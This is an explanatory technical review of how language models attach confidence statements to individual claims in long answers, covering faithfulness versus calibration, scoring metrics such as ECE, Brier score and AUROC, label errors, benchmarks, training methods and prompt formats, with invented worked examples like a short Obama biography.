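# Confidence Statements on Individual Claims in Long Answers from Language Models: Prompting, Training and Checking

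## What a confidence statement on each claim is, and what it should match

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Its longer answers usually mix true claims with doubtful and false ones, all stated with the same confidence. Confidence statements are one attempt to fix this. The model marks each claim with how likely it is to be true, as a number ("70%") or in words ("probably"), so that readers can see what to rely on and what to look up. Developers get this behaviour by prompting, which means asking for it in the model's instructions, or by further training, which changes the model itself. It is unclear whether the marks are accurate and whether later training preserves them.

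Take a short biography of Barack Obama, invented for illustration. A model would normally write something like this:

> Barack Obama is an American politician. He was born in Honolulu in 1961. He taught constitutional law at the University of Chicago, and his memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993.

With hedging words:

> Barack Obama is an American politician. He was born in Honolulu in 1961. He taught constitutional law, probably at the University of Chicago. I think his memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993, but I am not sure of the year.

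With percentages:

> Barack Obama is an American politician (99%). He was born in Honolulu (97%) in 1961 (96%). He taught constitutional law at the University of Chicago (85%), and his memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993 (40%).

The memoir came out in 1995. The rest is true.

The basic unit is the claim, a single statement that someone can check on its own. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model split each answer into claims of at most fifteen words and replace every pronoun with the name it stands for, so that "he was born in 1961" becomes "Barack Obama was born in 1961". The biography then holds five claims. A stricter splitter would find a sixth, that Obama wrote a memoir of that title; where to stop splitting is partly convention. Some methods, such as *LOVEC* (Zhang,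 Zhu and colleagues, 2025), work on whole sentences instead, because this saves the splitting step and people read sentences more easily than fragments. However, "He was born in Honolulu in 1961" then gets one confidence number for two facts.

A single score for the whole answer takes even less effort to produce but is much less useful. The five percentages above average 83% for the biography, which doesn't show that the memoir's date is the least certain claim. Abbasli and colleagues explain the difference for someone who has to act on an answer. A trustworthy 0.85 on one claim means that accepting it carries about a 15% risk of error, whereas 0.85 on a whole response combines reliable and unreliable sentences.

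Stated confidence is how likely the text makes a claim out to be. A percentage gives this directly, but hedges, the words and phrases that weaken a claim, have to be converted into a number. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, convert them by asking what probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Their scoring prompt assigns 0.8 to a claim that opens with "I think" and 0.5 to each of two alternatives that an answer leaves open. By this measure, the unhedged biography also contains confidence statements, because its wording presents every claim, including the wrong date, as close to certain.

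### The truth, or the model's own uncertainty

The 40% on the memoir's date could be judged against the facts or against the model's own uncertainty. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. It is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty.

Researchers usually measure a model's own uncertainty by running the same prompt many times. The software normally picks each next word at random, using probabilities the model computes, so each run, called a sample, can give a different answer. If nine samples in ten give 1961 as Obama's birth year, the sample agreement for that claim is 90%, and a faithful model states about 90% confidence. Yona and colleagues drew twenty further answers to each question and counted those that contradicted the first, because a test that required identical meaning would treat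 "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as a disagreement. In a long answer, a sample may also leave a claim out. Abbasli and colleagues count a sample as agreeing only if it contains the claim, so omission lowers the score. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether each sample supports the claim, and gives half credit where there is no clear verdict.

The two targets often agree, since a model that gives different dates across samples is often wrong about the date. They differ when the model gives the same wrong date, say 1993, in ten samples out of ten. If it then states 95% for 1993, the statement is faithful, because another sample would almost certainly give 1993 again, but it is a poor guide to the truth. One wrong claim at 95% doesn't prove bad calibration, because calibration is a property of many claims together and one in twenty claims at 95% should be wrong. The model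 is badly calibrated if it states 95% for many dates like this one. The invented figures below show an example.

| Sample agreement | Share of these claims that are true | Stated confidence | Faithful? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 95% | yes | yes |
| 10 of 10 | 50% | 95% | yes | no |
| 10 of 10 | 50% | 50% | no | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | yes | yes |

The case in the second row occurs in practice. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave trivia and science questions to nine Qwen and Llama models, from one billion to 72 billion parameters, and drew fifteen samples for every question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all fifteen samples repeated the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.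 A detector that looked for disagreement among samples did well on the varying errors and no better than chance on the self-consistent ones. The questions had short answers, so the study doesn't show how often such errors occur in long prose. If the pattern holds there, agreement among samples becomes a worse indicator of truth as models improve, because a growing share of the remaining errors are self-consistent.

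Abbasli and colleagues found the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On ordinary trivia, the claim scores they derived from the model itself differed from its actual accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the gap was 41 points, because the model had high confidence in the misconceptions and the scores reflected that confidence.

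Yona, Aharoni and Geva argue that faithfulness is a better target than calibration. Calibration requires a model to tell its true claims from its false ones, and a model that cannot do so can be calibrated only by hedging everything equally. They also imagine a model trained on conspiracy channels that has completely absorbed some falsehood. A calibrated answer would have to add "I'm really not sure" to a claim the model makes with full confidence, and so misreport its internal state. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, train for calibration but concede a related point, that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

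Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) conclude in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. Confident errors are then "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can cure. That is right about the errors, but the confidence can be corrected without teaching the model any new facts. On the same misconception questions, a simple correction that Abbasli and colleagues fitted on held-out data cut GPT-4o's gap from 28 points to 12. The correction in effect lowers the model's confidence on questions of this sort. Someone deciding whether to print the date 1993 would want that adjustment, but someone trying to find out what is inside the model would not, so the choice between the targets depends largely on which of these people the confidence is for.

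Work on one target also doesn't reliably help with the other. When Liu, Yona and colleagues tested sixteen models on ten datasets, existing methods for calibrating models to the facts mostly failed to make their hedges more faithful and sometimes made them less so. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) respond to this conflict by rewarding a model for both targets at once.

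### Calibrated and still useless

If a model put 80% on every claim in the biography, its calibration over this answer would be perfect, because four of the five claims are true, but the reader couldn't tell which one to check. The figures would lack discrimination, which means giving true claims higher confidence than false ones, whatever the absolute numbers. A model that gave 30% to each of the four true claims and 20% to the false one would rank them perfectly, but its figures would be badly wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general form of the first case, a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

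Wrong figures are much easier to fix than a poor ranking. If true claims reliably get 30% and false ones 20%, a fixed conversion table can correct the numbers afterwards. If the figures don't separate true claims from false ones, no conversion can make them do so. Better calibration can also come with worse ranking, as Abbasli and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on trivia show. Their method had the tiny calibration gap already mentioned, but it ranked a correct item above an incorrect one only 62% of the time. An uncorrected baseline had a gap of nine points but ranked such pairs correctly 77% of the time.

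When a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, filtering out doubtful answers also removes many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on a quarter of its answers and whose confidence ranks them about as well as published methods do. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of the correct ones. They base their case for hedging on this figure, since a hedged answer still reaches the reader. The simulation used realistic inputs but covered only short factual answers.

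### How developers train a model to do this

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights until it tends to produce outputs like the examples it is given. Teaching a model to write the percentage version of the biography this way requires many texts of that kind. This trains the model for faithfulness if the percentages in those texts come from sample agreement, or for calibration if they come from a fact-checker.

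In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The model doesn't need an example answer to copy. A reward for confidence might be high when a false date gets 10% and low when it gets 95%. Both Zhang and colleagues and Liu, Caciularu and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning to SFT alone because imitation treats "70%" and "90%" only as different strings, while a reward can penalize a small error in confidence less than a large one.

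Two training procedures recur, direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO trains on pairs of outputs, making the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Zhang and colleagues built pairs with identical sentences, giving the better version the fact-checker's scores and the worse one random scores that differed from them. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and each answer gets a reward. Answers that beat the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues point out that, when training confidence statements, the same answers can also be used to measure agreement.

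Preference tuning trains a model on general judgments, from people or another model, of which of two answers is better. Developers often first train a reward model to predict those judgments, then use it to score new answers during reinforcement learning. They can also run DPO directly on the judged pairs. The procedure may therefore be the same as in the confidence training of Zhang and colleagues, but the answers in their pairs differ only in how accurate the confidence scores are. A judge of general quality may never have checked whether a "probably" was warranted, and if such judges prefer assured prose, preference tuning can undo what the model learned in earlier training.

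### From single answers to long ones

Early work attached one confidence to one short answer. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, tested the chatbot BlenderBot on trivia questions. It sounded sure in 29% of its answers and was right in about 14% of those. They trained a predictor to estimate from the chatbot's internal states whether an answer was correct, and trained a second version of the chatbot to reword the answer at a chosen level of confidence. Confident answers were then right 38.9% of the time instead of 13.7%, largely because the chatbot gave far fewer of them; overall accuracy hardly changed. Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow its answer to an arithmetic question with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". The training label was the model's own success rate on that type of problem.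 After training on addition and subtraction, its calibration carried over well to questions with several correct answers, but on multiplication and division its error only matched that of a constant guess. Neither method handles the many claims in a paragraph. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to short-answer calibration in general in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their model writes whole paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of", and its training reward depends on how well a reader of the text can answer related questions. A year later, Zhang and colleagues trained models to put a score after every sentence as they write, which took about a twentieth of the time of methods that compare repeated samples.

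## Scoring stated confidence against the facts

To score a model's stated confidence against the facts, researchers turn its answers into a list of claims, each with a probability and a verdict, and compute a few numbers from the list. Most of the judgement goes into making the list. When Band and colleagues scored 500 biographies this way, they used another language model, Anthropic's Claude 2, for nearly all of this step.

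Claude 2 split each biography into claims and removed opinions such as "Obama is an inspiring speaker", because confidence in an opinion can't be scored as right or wrong. It then compared each remaining claim with paragraphs from Wikipedia and labelled it true or false. The label has to apply to the claim without its hedge, since "He probably taught at the University of Chicago" is arguably correct even if he taught elsewhere. The hedge is therefore expressed as a probability, and the label applies to "Obama taught at the University of Chicago".

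Scoring choices can change the results a lot. Suppose the evidence supports 80 of 100 claims, contradicts 5 and doesn't mention the other 15. Accuracy is 94% if the scorer drops the unmentioned claims and 80% if the scorer counts them as false. Vague claims count as much as precise ones, although "born in the 1960s" is easier to get right than "born in 1961". Band and colleagues were surprised that one of their hedging models made more accurate claims than a model they had trained for factual accuracy. They attributed this to the hedging model's claims being less precise.

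### Turning hedges into probabilities

A percentage can go on the list unchanged. To turn hedges into numbers, Band and colleagues gave Claude 2 a short table of phrases with the consensus probabilities that Wallsten (1990) found in a study of human readers, and let it estimate a value for any phrase not in the table.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0.05 |
| Doubtful | 0.10 |
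| Improbable | 0.10 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 |
| Possible | 0.30 |
| Tossup | 0.50 |
| Good chance | 0.65 |
| Likely | 0.75 |
| Probable | 0.75 |
| Almost certain | 0.95 |

In the hedged biography of Obama, "probably at the University of Chicago" would go on the list at about 0.75. Wallsten's figures have no entry for "I think", "I believe" or "I am confident". The last two recur throughout the sample texts from Band and colleagues' own model, so many of the probabilities for its verbal hedges are Claude 2's estimates. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a longer table from a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022), which gives averages with confidence intervals for 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". Those intervals show how precisely the studies estimate the average reader's interpretation, not how much individual readers differ.

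People agree on the order of phrases that express confidence. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker believes it is "likely" or "unlikely" that, for instance, her boss has two pets. The participants rated how probable the speaker thought it was. They could not know the answer, so their own beliefs had little chance to interfere. Across 14 phrases, the most common rating rose steadily with the strength of the wording. Individual readings vary much more. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prints sample sentences, each rated by five people, and the ratings for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" run from 45 to 65.

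One of those sample sentences has no hedge, and its raters put it between 70 and 85, below the 85 to 95 for a sentence that opens with "I'm positive". Band and colleagues instead set the confidence of models that don't hedge to 100%. Their human readers agreed with this almost perfectly, but had been told to take the text literally and ignore what they knew. The choice affects any comparison between a model that hedges and one that doesn't. If 60% of the claims from a model that doesn't hedge are true, its confidence is 40 points too high if plain statements count as certain, and about 18 points too high if readers take them as 78% likely.

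Instead of using a table, a scorer can also ask a judge model how probable the wording makes a claim sound, as Yona and colleagues did. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, and it put the phrases in a sensible order. However, a judge's own knowledge of whether a claim is true can affect its rating. Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested converted phrases to numbers much as people do, but their numbers depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. ChatGPT, given two summaries that both called a finding "probable", wrote a confident headline for the one about human causes of climate change and a weak one for the one about vaccines and autism. A judge with this bias can make the tested model's wording seem to separate true claims from false ones better than it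 does.

### Three scores for ten claims

Suppose the finished list has ten claims. The model gave five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are true. It gave the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are true.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The scorer sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence and compares the two within each bin:

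> ECE = sum over all bins of (claims in the bin ÷ all claims) × |share of true claims − average confidence|

Of the claims stated with 0.9 confidence, 80% are true, a gap of 0.1. Of those stated with 0.6 confidence, 40% are true, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared error. With *p* for the stated probability of a claim, and *y* equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

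> Brier score = average over all claims of (*p* − *y*)²

The four true claims at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the false one contributes 0.81. The two true claims at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three false ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten claims, is 0.225. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when the model states the probability it actually assigns to each claim.

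AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a true claim outranks a false one:

> AUROC = (pairs in which the true claim has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one true and one false claim

Pairing each of six true claims with each of four false ones makes 24 pairs. In 12 pairs, the true claim has a confidence of 0.9 and the false one 0.6. In two pairs, the confidences are reversed. The other ten are ties, which count as half each. The score is therefore (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

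A constant model assigns 0.6 to every claim. Six of the ten claims are true, so its ECE is zero, but its figures are as useless as assigning 80% to every claim in the Obama biography. The table below adds a third case, in which someone corrects the first model by lowering its 0.9 to 0.8 and its 0.6 to 0.4.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
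| 0.6 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Judged by ECE alone, the constant model beats the first model. It loses on the Brier score, but only narrowly, because the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. The first model's 0.225 is the constant model's 0.24, minus 0.04 for separating a better group of claims from a worse one, plus 0.025 for stating the wrong confidence for both groups. The Brier score also depends heavily on accuracy. A constant model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every claim scores 0.09, far better than any row of the table, with no discrimination. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between models that make different claims.

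ECE also depends on how the scorer draws the bins. If all five claims at 0.9 were true, the model would be underconfident by 0.1 there and overconfident by 0.2 at 0.6, for an ECE of 0.15. In one wide bin, these errors would partly cancel and the ECE would fall to 0.05. Band and colleagues used ten bins for the biographies, and for their main tests they applied ECE to the forecasts of someone who had read the text. They also drew reliability diagrams, which plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and a model that always states the same confidence appears as a single point.

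AUROC needs no bins and depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the safest of the three for hedged text, because mistakes in the hedge table don't affect it as long as the phrases stay in the right order. But the result depends on which claims the scorer pairs. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) distinguishes macro-AUROC, which pairs claims from all answers, from micro-AUROC, which pairs only claims from the same answer. For example, a famous person's biography might have nine of ten claims true, all stated at 0.9, and an obscure person's might have four of ten true, all stated at 0.4. The ECE is zero and the macro-AUROC is 0.77. Within either biography the AUROC is 0.5, so the confidences don't help someone reading just one of them decide which claim to look up.

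### Sentences that are partly true

Methods that score whole sentences have to handle sentences that are half right, such as "He was born in Honolulu in 1962". Zhang and colleagues therefore use soft labels. Their fact-checker, OpenAI's GPT-4o with Wikipedia pages or Google search results as evidence, rates each sentence between 0 and 1, and the model under test states its confidence on the same scale. The Brier score then uses the soft label in place of *y*, and ECE uses the average label in each bin in place of the share of true claims. They also report ECE-M, a variant of ECE for soft labels from Huang and colleagues (2024).

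AUROC requires a yes or no for every item, so they measure discrimination by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the sentences by confidence with their order by label. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, and with *d* for the difference between a sentence's two ranks and *n* for the number of sentences:

> Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

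If three sentences have labels of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the confidences reverse the order of the top two sentences, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

In results from Zhang and colleagues, one model behaved much like the constant model in the worked example. They prompted Meta's Llama 3 8B, without further training, for a confidence on each sentence about things that users had brought up with chatbots. Its ECE-M was 6.0 on a scale of 100, which looks good, but its Spearman correlation was only 9.1, close to no ranking at all. LUQ, a method that derives confidence from repeated samples, had a correlation of 56.8 on the same dataset, but its ECE-M was much worse, at 21.5, and its Brier score was also worse, at 14.5 against 10.8. The two error scores alone would therefore favor the prompted model, even though its confidence hardly separates true sentences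 from false ones.

Soft labels make a stated confidence ambiguous. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the whole sentence is as likely true as not, or that half of it is true, and the two meanings need different checks.

### When the labels are wrong

All these scores depend on the labels being correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, reviewed biography claims that a judge model had marked as contradicted by Wikipedia and overturned 15 of 20 verdicts. On short trivia answers, correcting the automatic labels raised the measured accuracy of two models from 86% to 90.9% and from 88% to 91.9%. They checked only items marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise measured accuracy, and any errors wrongly marked as correct remained in the data.

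Wrong labels make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model states 0.9 confidence in a set of claims and exactly 90% of them are true, flipping one label in ten at random lowers its measured accuracy to 82%, eight points below its stated confidence.

Random labelling errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5. For lists with equally many true and false claims, Amit and colleagues show that if the real AUROC is *A* and a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the measured value drops by about *e* × |2*A* − 1|. With one label in ten wrong, a perfect ranking scores 0.90, a ranking with a real AUROC of 0.8 scores 0.74, and a useless ranking still scores 0.5. The gap between any two methods shrinks by a fifth.

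Wrong labels lower AUROC more when true claims far outnumber false ones, as they usually do in long answers. Suppose a model ranks 100 claims perfectly, and 20 of them are labelled false but only 5 actually are. If the other 15 are ordinary true claims, each outranks about half of the remaining true claims. The measured AUROC is then (5 × 1 + 15 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or about 0.63, instead of the 1 that correct labels would give.

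Label errors that aren't random can improve the score instead. Amit and colleagues cite work by Santilli and colleagues (2025) on label errors that share a bias with the confidence scores. If the judge and the model under test make the same mistake, a false claim gets high confidence and a label of "true". Checking a sample of labels by hand catches this only if the sample includes claims that the judge labeled true.

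### A benchmark that needs no judge

Amit and colleagues built a benchmark, SALT, to avoid using a judge. A program generates tasks that each have one long correct answer, known in advance. The six tasks in the main results are multiplying matrices, computing a Kronecker product (every entry of one matrix times the whole of another), predicting the output of a Python function, deducing truth values in logic, writing out the complement of a DNA sequence, and collecting all words of one category from a passage in order. Together they contain more than 50,000 checkable items, such as single matrix entries. An item is correct only if it matches the known answer exactly and is in the right position. Because the program can generate unlimited new instances, models can't have memorized the answers.

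Exact labels depend on strict positions, so if a model leaves out one item, everything after it may count as wrong even where the content is right. When Amit and colleagues allowed shifted items to be realigned, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. The ranking of models by accuracy still resembles their ranking on established tests, with correlations of 0.84 for MMLU-Pro and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions.

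SALT evaluates more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and derives confidence mainly from the probabilities that a model computes for each piece of text as it writes. The confidence that models stated when asked was significantly worse in both calibration and ranking. SALT's main findings therefore bear on stated confidence only indirectly. Its tasks also require computation and careful copying, whereas a biography depends on remembered facts.

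Within a single answer, many models ranked their items little better than chance, with a micro-AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. In pooled comparisons, whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, were much easier to rank than single items, but calibration was about the same for both. Amit and colleagues suggest that the strict positions may play a part, but don't claim to explain the result fully. If the pattern holds for prose, sentence-level scores will tend to show better discrimination than claim-level scores, so the two should be in separate tables.

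Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they reasoned. A model that reasons writes out intermediate steps before its answer, either because the prompt asks for them or because it was trained to. Their most surprising finding was that reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78% in relative terms and lowered ECE, but made AUROC worse. The size of the drop in AUROC is unclear. The main text of the paper gives 23.3%, while an appendix gives median drops of about 5% for models trained to reason, 2% for prompting alone and 11.6% for both together.

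The gain in calibration came entirely from the gain in accuracy. A model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0.45 when half its claims are true and 0.05 when 90% are, although it has learned nothing about which claims are doubtful. A newer model may have a lower ECE only because it is right more often.

### What to report

The ten claims of the worked example are far too few to judge a model by. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 0.9 to five claims and 0.6 to five others, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.14, nearly the same as the 0.15 of the example. With a thousand claims in the same proportions, it would be about 0.014. Claims from one answer also tend to go wrong together, so a thousand claims from twenty answers are weaker evidence than a thousand claims from five hundred answers. In SALT, once 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong,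 the next item was right only about half the time. When Amit and colleagues corrupted earlier items in the DNA task, later ones got worse.

Anyone judging a system that attaches confidence to claims should ask for at least the following:

- Accuracy, as the share of claims that are true, with the rule for claims that the evidence doesn't settle and the result of a hand check of the labels, including some that the judge marked as true.
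- Calibration, as ECE with the number of bins or, better, a reliability diagram. For hedged text this includes the table or prompt that produced the probabilities and the value given to unhedged claims.
- Discrimination, as AUROC or, with soft labels, Spearman correlation, within single answers as well as over all of them.
- The number of claims, how many of them are false, and how many answers they come from. AUROC rests on the false claims as much as on the true ones, so a list of 1,000 claims with eight errors says little about whether the model can spot an error.

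## Prompting a model for a confidence on each claim

The easiest way to get a confidence for every claim is to ask the model for one. A prompt takes minutes to write and works on commercial models that outsiders can use only by sending and receiving text. Large models readily produce these numbers, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale and to change with the wording of the prompt.

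### Five formats

The lightest format puts a number after every sentence:

> Write a short biography of Barack Obama. After each sentence, give in parentheses the probability, as a percentage, that everything in the sentence is true.

The answer would contain sentences such as "He was born in Honolulu in 1961 (93%)." This adds a few characters per sentence and no further calls to the model. A program can find and remove the numbers, though it needs a more distinctive marker than parentheses if the text might contain other percentages, such as election results. The numbers clutter the page if they stay in. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, suggest showing the whole text and highlighting whatever falls below a confidence that the user chooses. Small models may not keep to the format. Zhang and colleagues found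 that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B often broke it when given only the prompt, and first fine-tuned both on examples.

A structured list gives up the prose:

> State five facts about Barack Obama, one per line. Each line must make sense on its own, so use his name instead of "he". End each line with a vertical bar and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the fact is true.

A prompt can ask for a list of facts with a probability after each, such as "Barack Obama was born in 1961 | 0.96". This avoids the need for a second model to split the answer into claims, and a program can read the result reliably, but a list of isolated facts is a poor biography. Asking for prose and a list in one answer gives the reader both, at roughly twice the length. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a layout of this kind, with a section where a first-person remark about certainty follows each claim, then a list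 of all claims with their final numbers. A program should check that the two parts match. If the prompt asks for a fixed number of facts, the model can pick those it is most likely to get right and leave out the doubtful ones.

In a second pass, the model rates a text that already exists:

> Below is a biography of Barack Obama. How likely is this statement from it to be true: "Obama's memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993"? Reply with a percentage only.

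The biography stays unchanged, and its author could be another model or a person. The prompt should include the full text, because a sentence that begins with "he" may be unclear alone. This format takes the most calls. A biography with forty claims needs one call to split it into claims and forty more to rate them. Rating all forty in one call takes less compute, but each rating can then influence the next.

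A fixed scale of phrases replaces the number:

> How likely is the statement to be true? Answer with exactly one of these: no chance (under 5%), unlikely (5–35%), toss-up (35–65%), likely (65–95%), almost certain (over 95%).

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. Abbasli and colleagues used fourteen levels. Because the scale defines each phrase, a program can convert the answer with a lookup table, without a judge model. The phrases also read more naturally than percentages, but a reader who sees "likely" without the scale will assign it their own number. The main weakness is that the scale is coarse where most claims lie. If 94% of a model's claims are true, a top phrase covering everything above 90% will probably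 apply to most of the text.

Finally, the confidence can be part of the prose:

> Write a short biography of Barack Obama for a general reader. State plainly what you are sure of. Where you are unsure of a detail, say so in the same sentence, and use weaker wording the less sure you are.

Hedging in ordinary language takes almost no effort to write and reads best. A program can extract very little from it, so scoring needs a judge model to find the claims and interpret the hedges. Zhang and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison for this reason. A sentence without a hedge is also ambiguous, since the model may be confident in the claim or may have failed to hedge. Numeric tags avoid this ambiguity because a missing tag is easy to see.

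### Choices that cut across the formats

If the model is 97% sure of Honolulu and 96% sure of 1961, and errors in the two are independent, its confidence in a sentence stating both should be 93%. However, Wu and colleagues found that wrong mathematical solutions often contain several mistakes, so multiplying the confidences usually gives too low a figure for the whole. A prompt can avoid the problem by asking for one fact per sentence, but this makes the prose choppy.

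The prompt should also state what a confidence assumes. If a step in a calculation follows correctly from an earlier wrong result, it is unclear whether that step counts as right. Wu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the model's private reasoning, where a model may confidently point out its own earlier mistake, so they asked for confidence only on the steps of the final solution. Abbasli and colleagues give similar advice for models that write long reasoning before they answer, because claims taken from that reasoning include many intermediate guesses, which dilute the average for the answer itself.

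Numbers are the better choice when software will use the result, because a developer can correct them or apply a threshold without changing the text. The software can still show the reader a word or a colour, which may be safer. Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise number too much.

Whether to ask for confidence during writing or afterwards depends on the model. Meyer and colleagues compared the two on 99 trivia questions with short answers. DeepSeek Flash was much better calibrated when it gave its confidence with the answer, with an ECE of 0.03 against 0.13 for a second pass. In the second pass it was underconfident, averaging 78% confidence when 91% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was also somewhat better calibrated when it gave its confidence with the answer (0.05 against 0.07), but its second-pass confidence ranked right answers above wrong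 ones slightly more often. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so the small differences mean little. The choice hardly matters for Llama 3 8B, since Zhang and colleagues found that its confidence ranked sentences poorly either way.

A second pass can also cross-examine the model with follow-up questions and look for contradictions. Abbasli and colleagues tested one such method on questions about common misconceptions, where it gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.41 for their own claim-level method. With Mistral 7B, however, the cross-examination gave an ECE of almost 1, so it does not work well for every model.

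### Reasoning before the number

Models write from left to right, so a confidence number placed before a claim can reflect that claim only if the model has already worked out what it will say. Wu and colleagues' prompt puts the number first but asks the model to reason privately beforehand and to include in that reasoning a confidence for each step and the main source of any doubt.

The evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give a probability with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. Some of the gain may come from better answers, which the Brier score also rewards. When Abbasli and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by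 step on trivia, its ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.047, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.59 to 0.53, close to chance.

What the model reasons about seems to matter more. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list the possible answers to a question and divide 100% among them, with "None of the above" for anything they had not thought of. On questions without fixed options, this lowered GPT-4.1's ECE to 0.100, from 0.277 when it gave a single number. On multiple-choice questions, ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.136 and AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed. Asking for only two guesses, each with a probability, gave about half of the improvement in ECE.

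Removing the prompt's rule that the probabilities must add up to 100% raised GPT-4.1's ECE on the questions without fixed options to 0.175. Removing "None of the above" raised it only to 0.126, but raised the ECE of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.33 to 0.50.

Wang and colleagues tested single answers. For a claim in a long answer, the same idea would work best as a second pass:

> In which year did *Dreams from My Father* come out? List the possible years with a probability for each, and add "another year". The probabilities must add up to 100%.

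If 1995 got 45% and 1993 got 40%, the method would have revealed the model's mistake as well as its uncertainty. The method suits names, dates and places. It is awkward for "Obama is an American politician", which has no obvious list of alternatives. It also takes too much computation to run on every claim, so it would make sense to use it only on the few that matter most.

### Five false claims in a hundred

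The test closest to the Obama example comes from a small September 2026 preprint. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of twenty people and give a probability for each claim in the same response. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the probabilities. After a hand check of the claims marked false, 83 of the 100 claims were supported, five were contradicted, and there was not enough evidence to judge the other twelve.

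The average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.88, which is a good ranking, but there were only five contradicted claims, so moving one of them from below all the supported claims to above them would have lowered the AUROC by 0.2. One contradicted claim got a confidence of at least 0.90.

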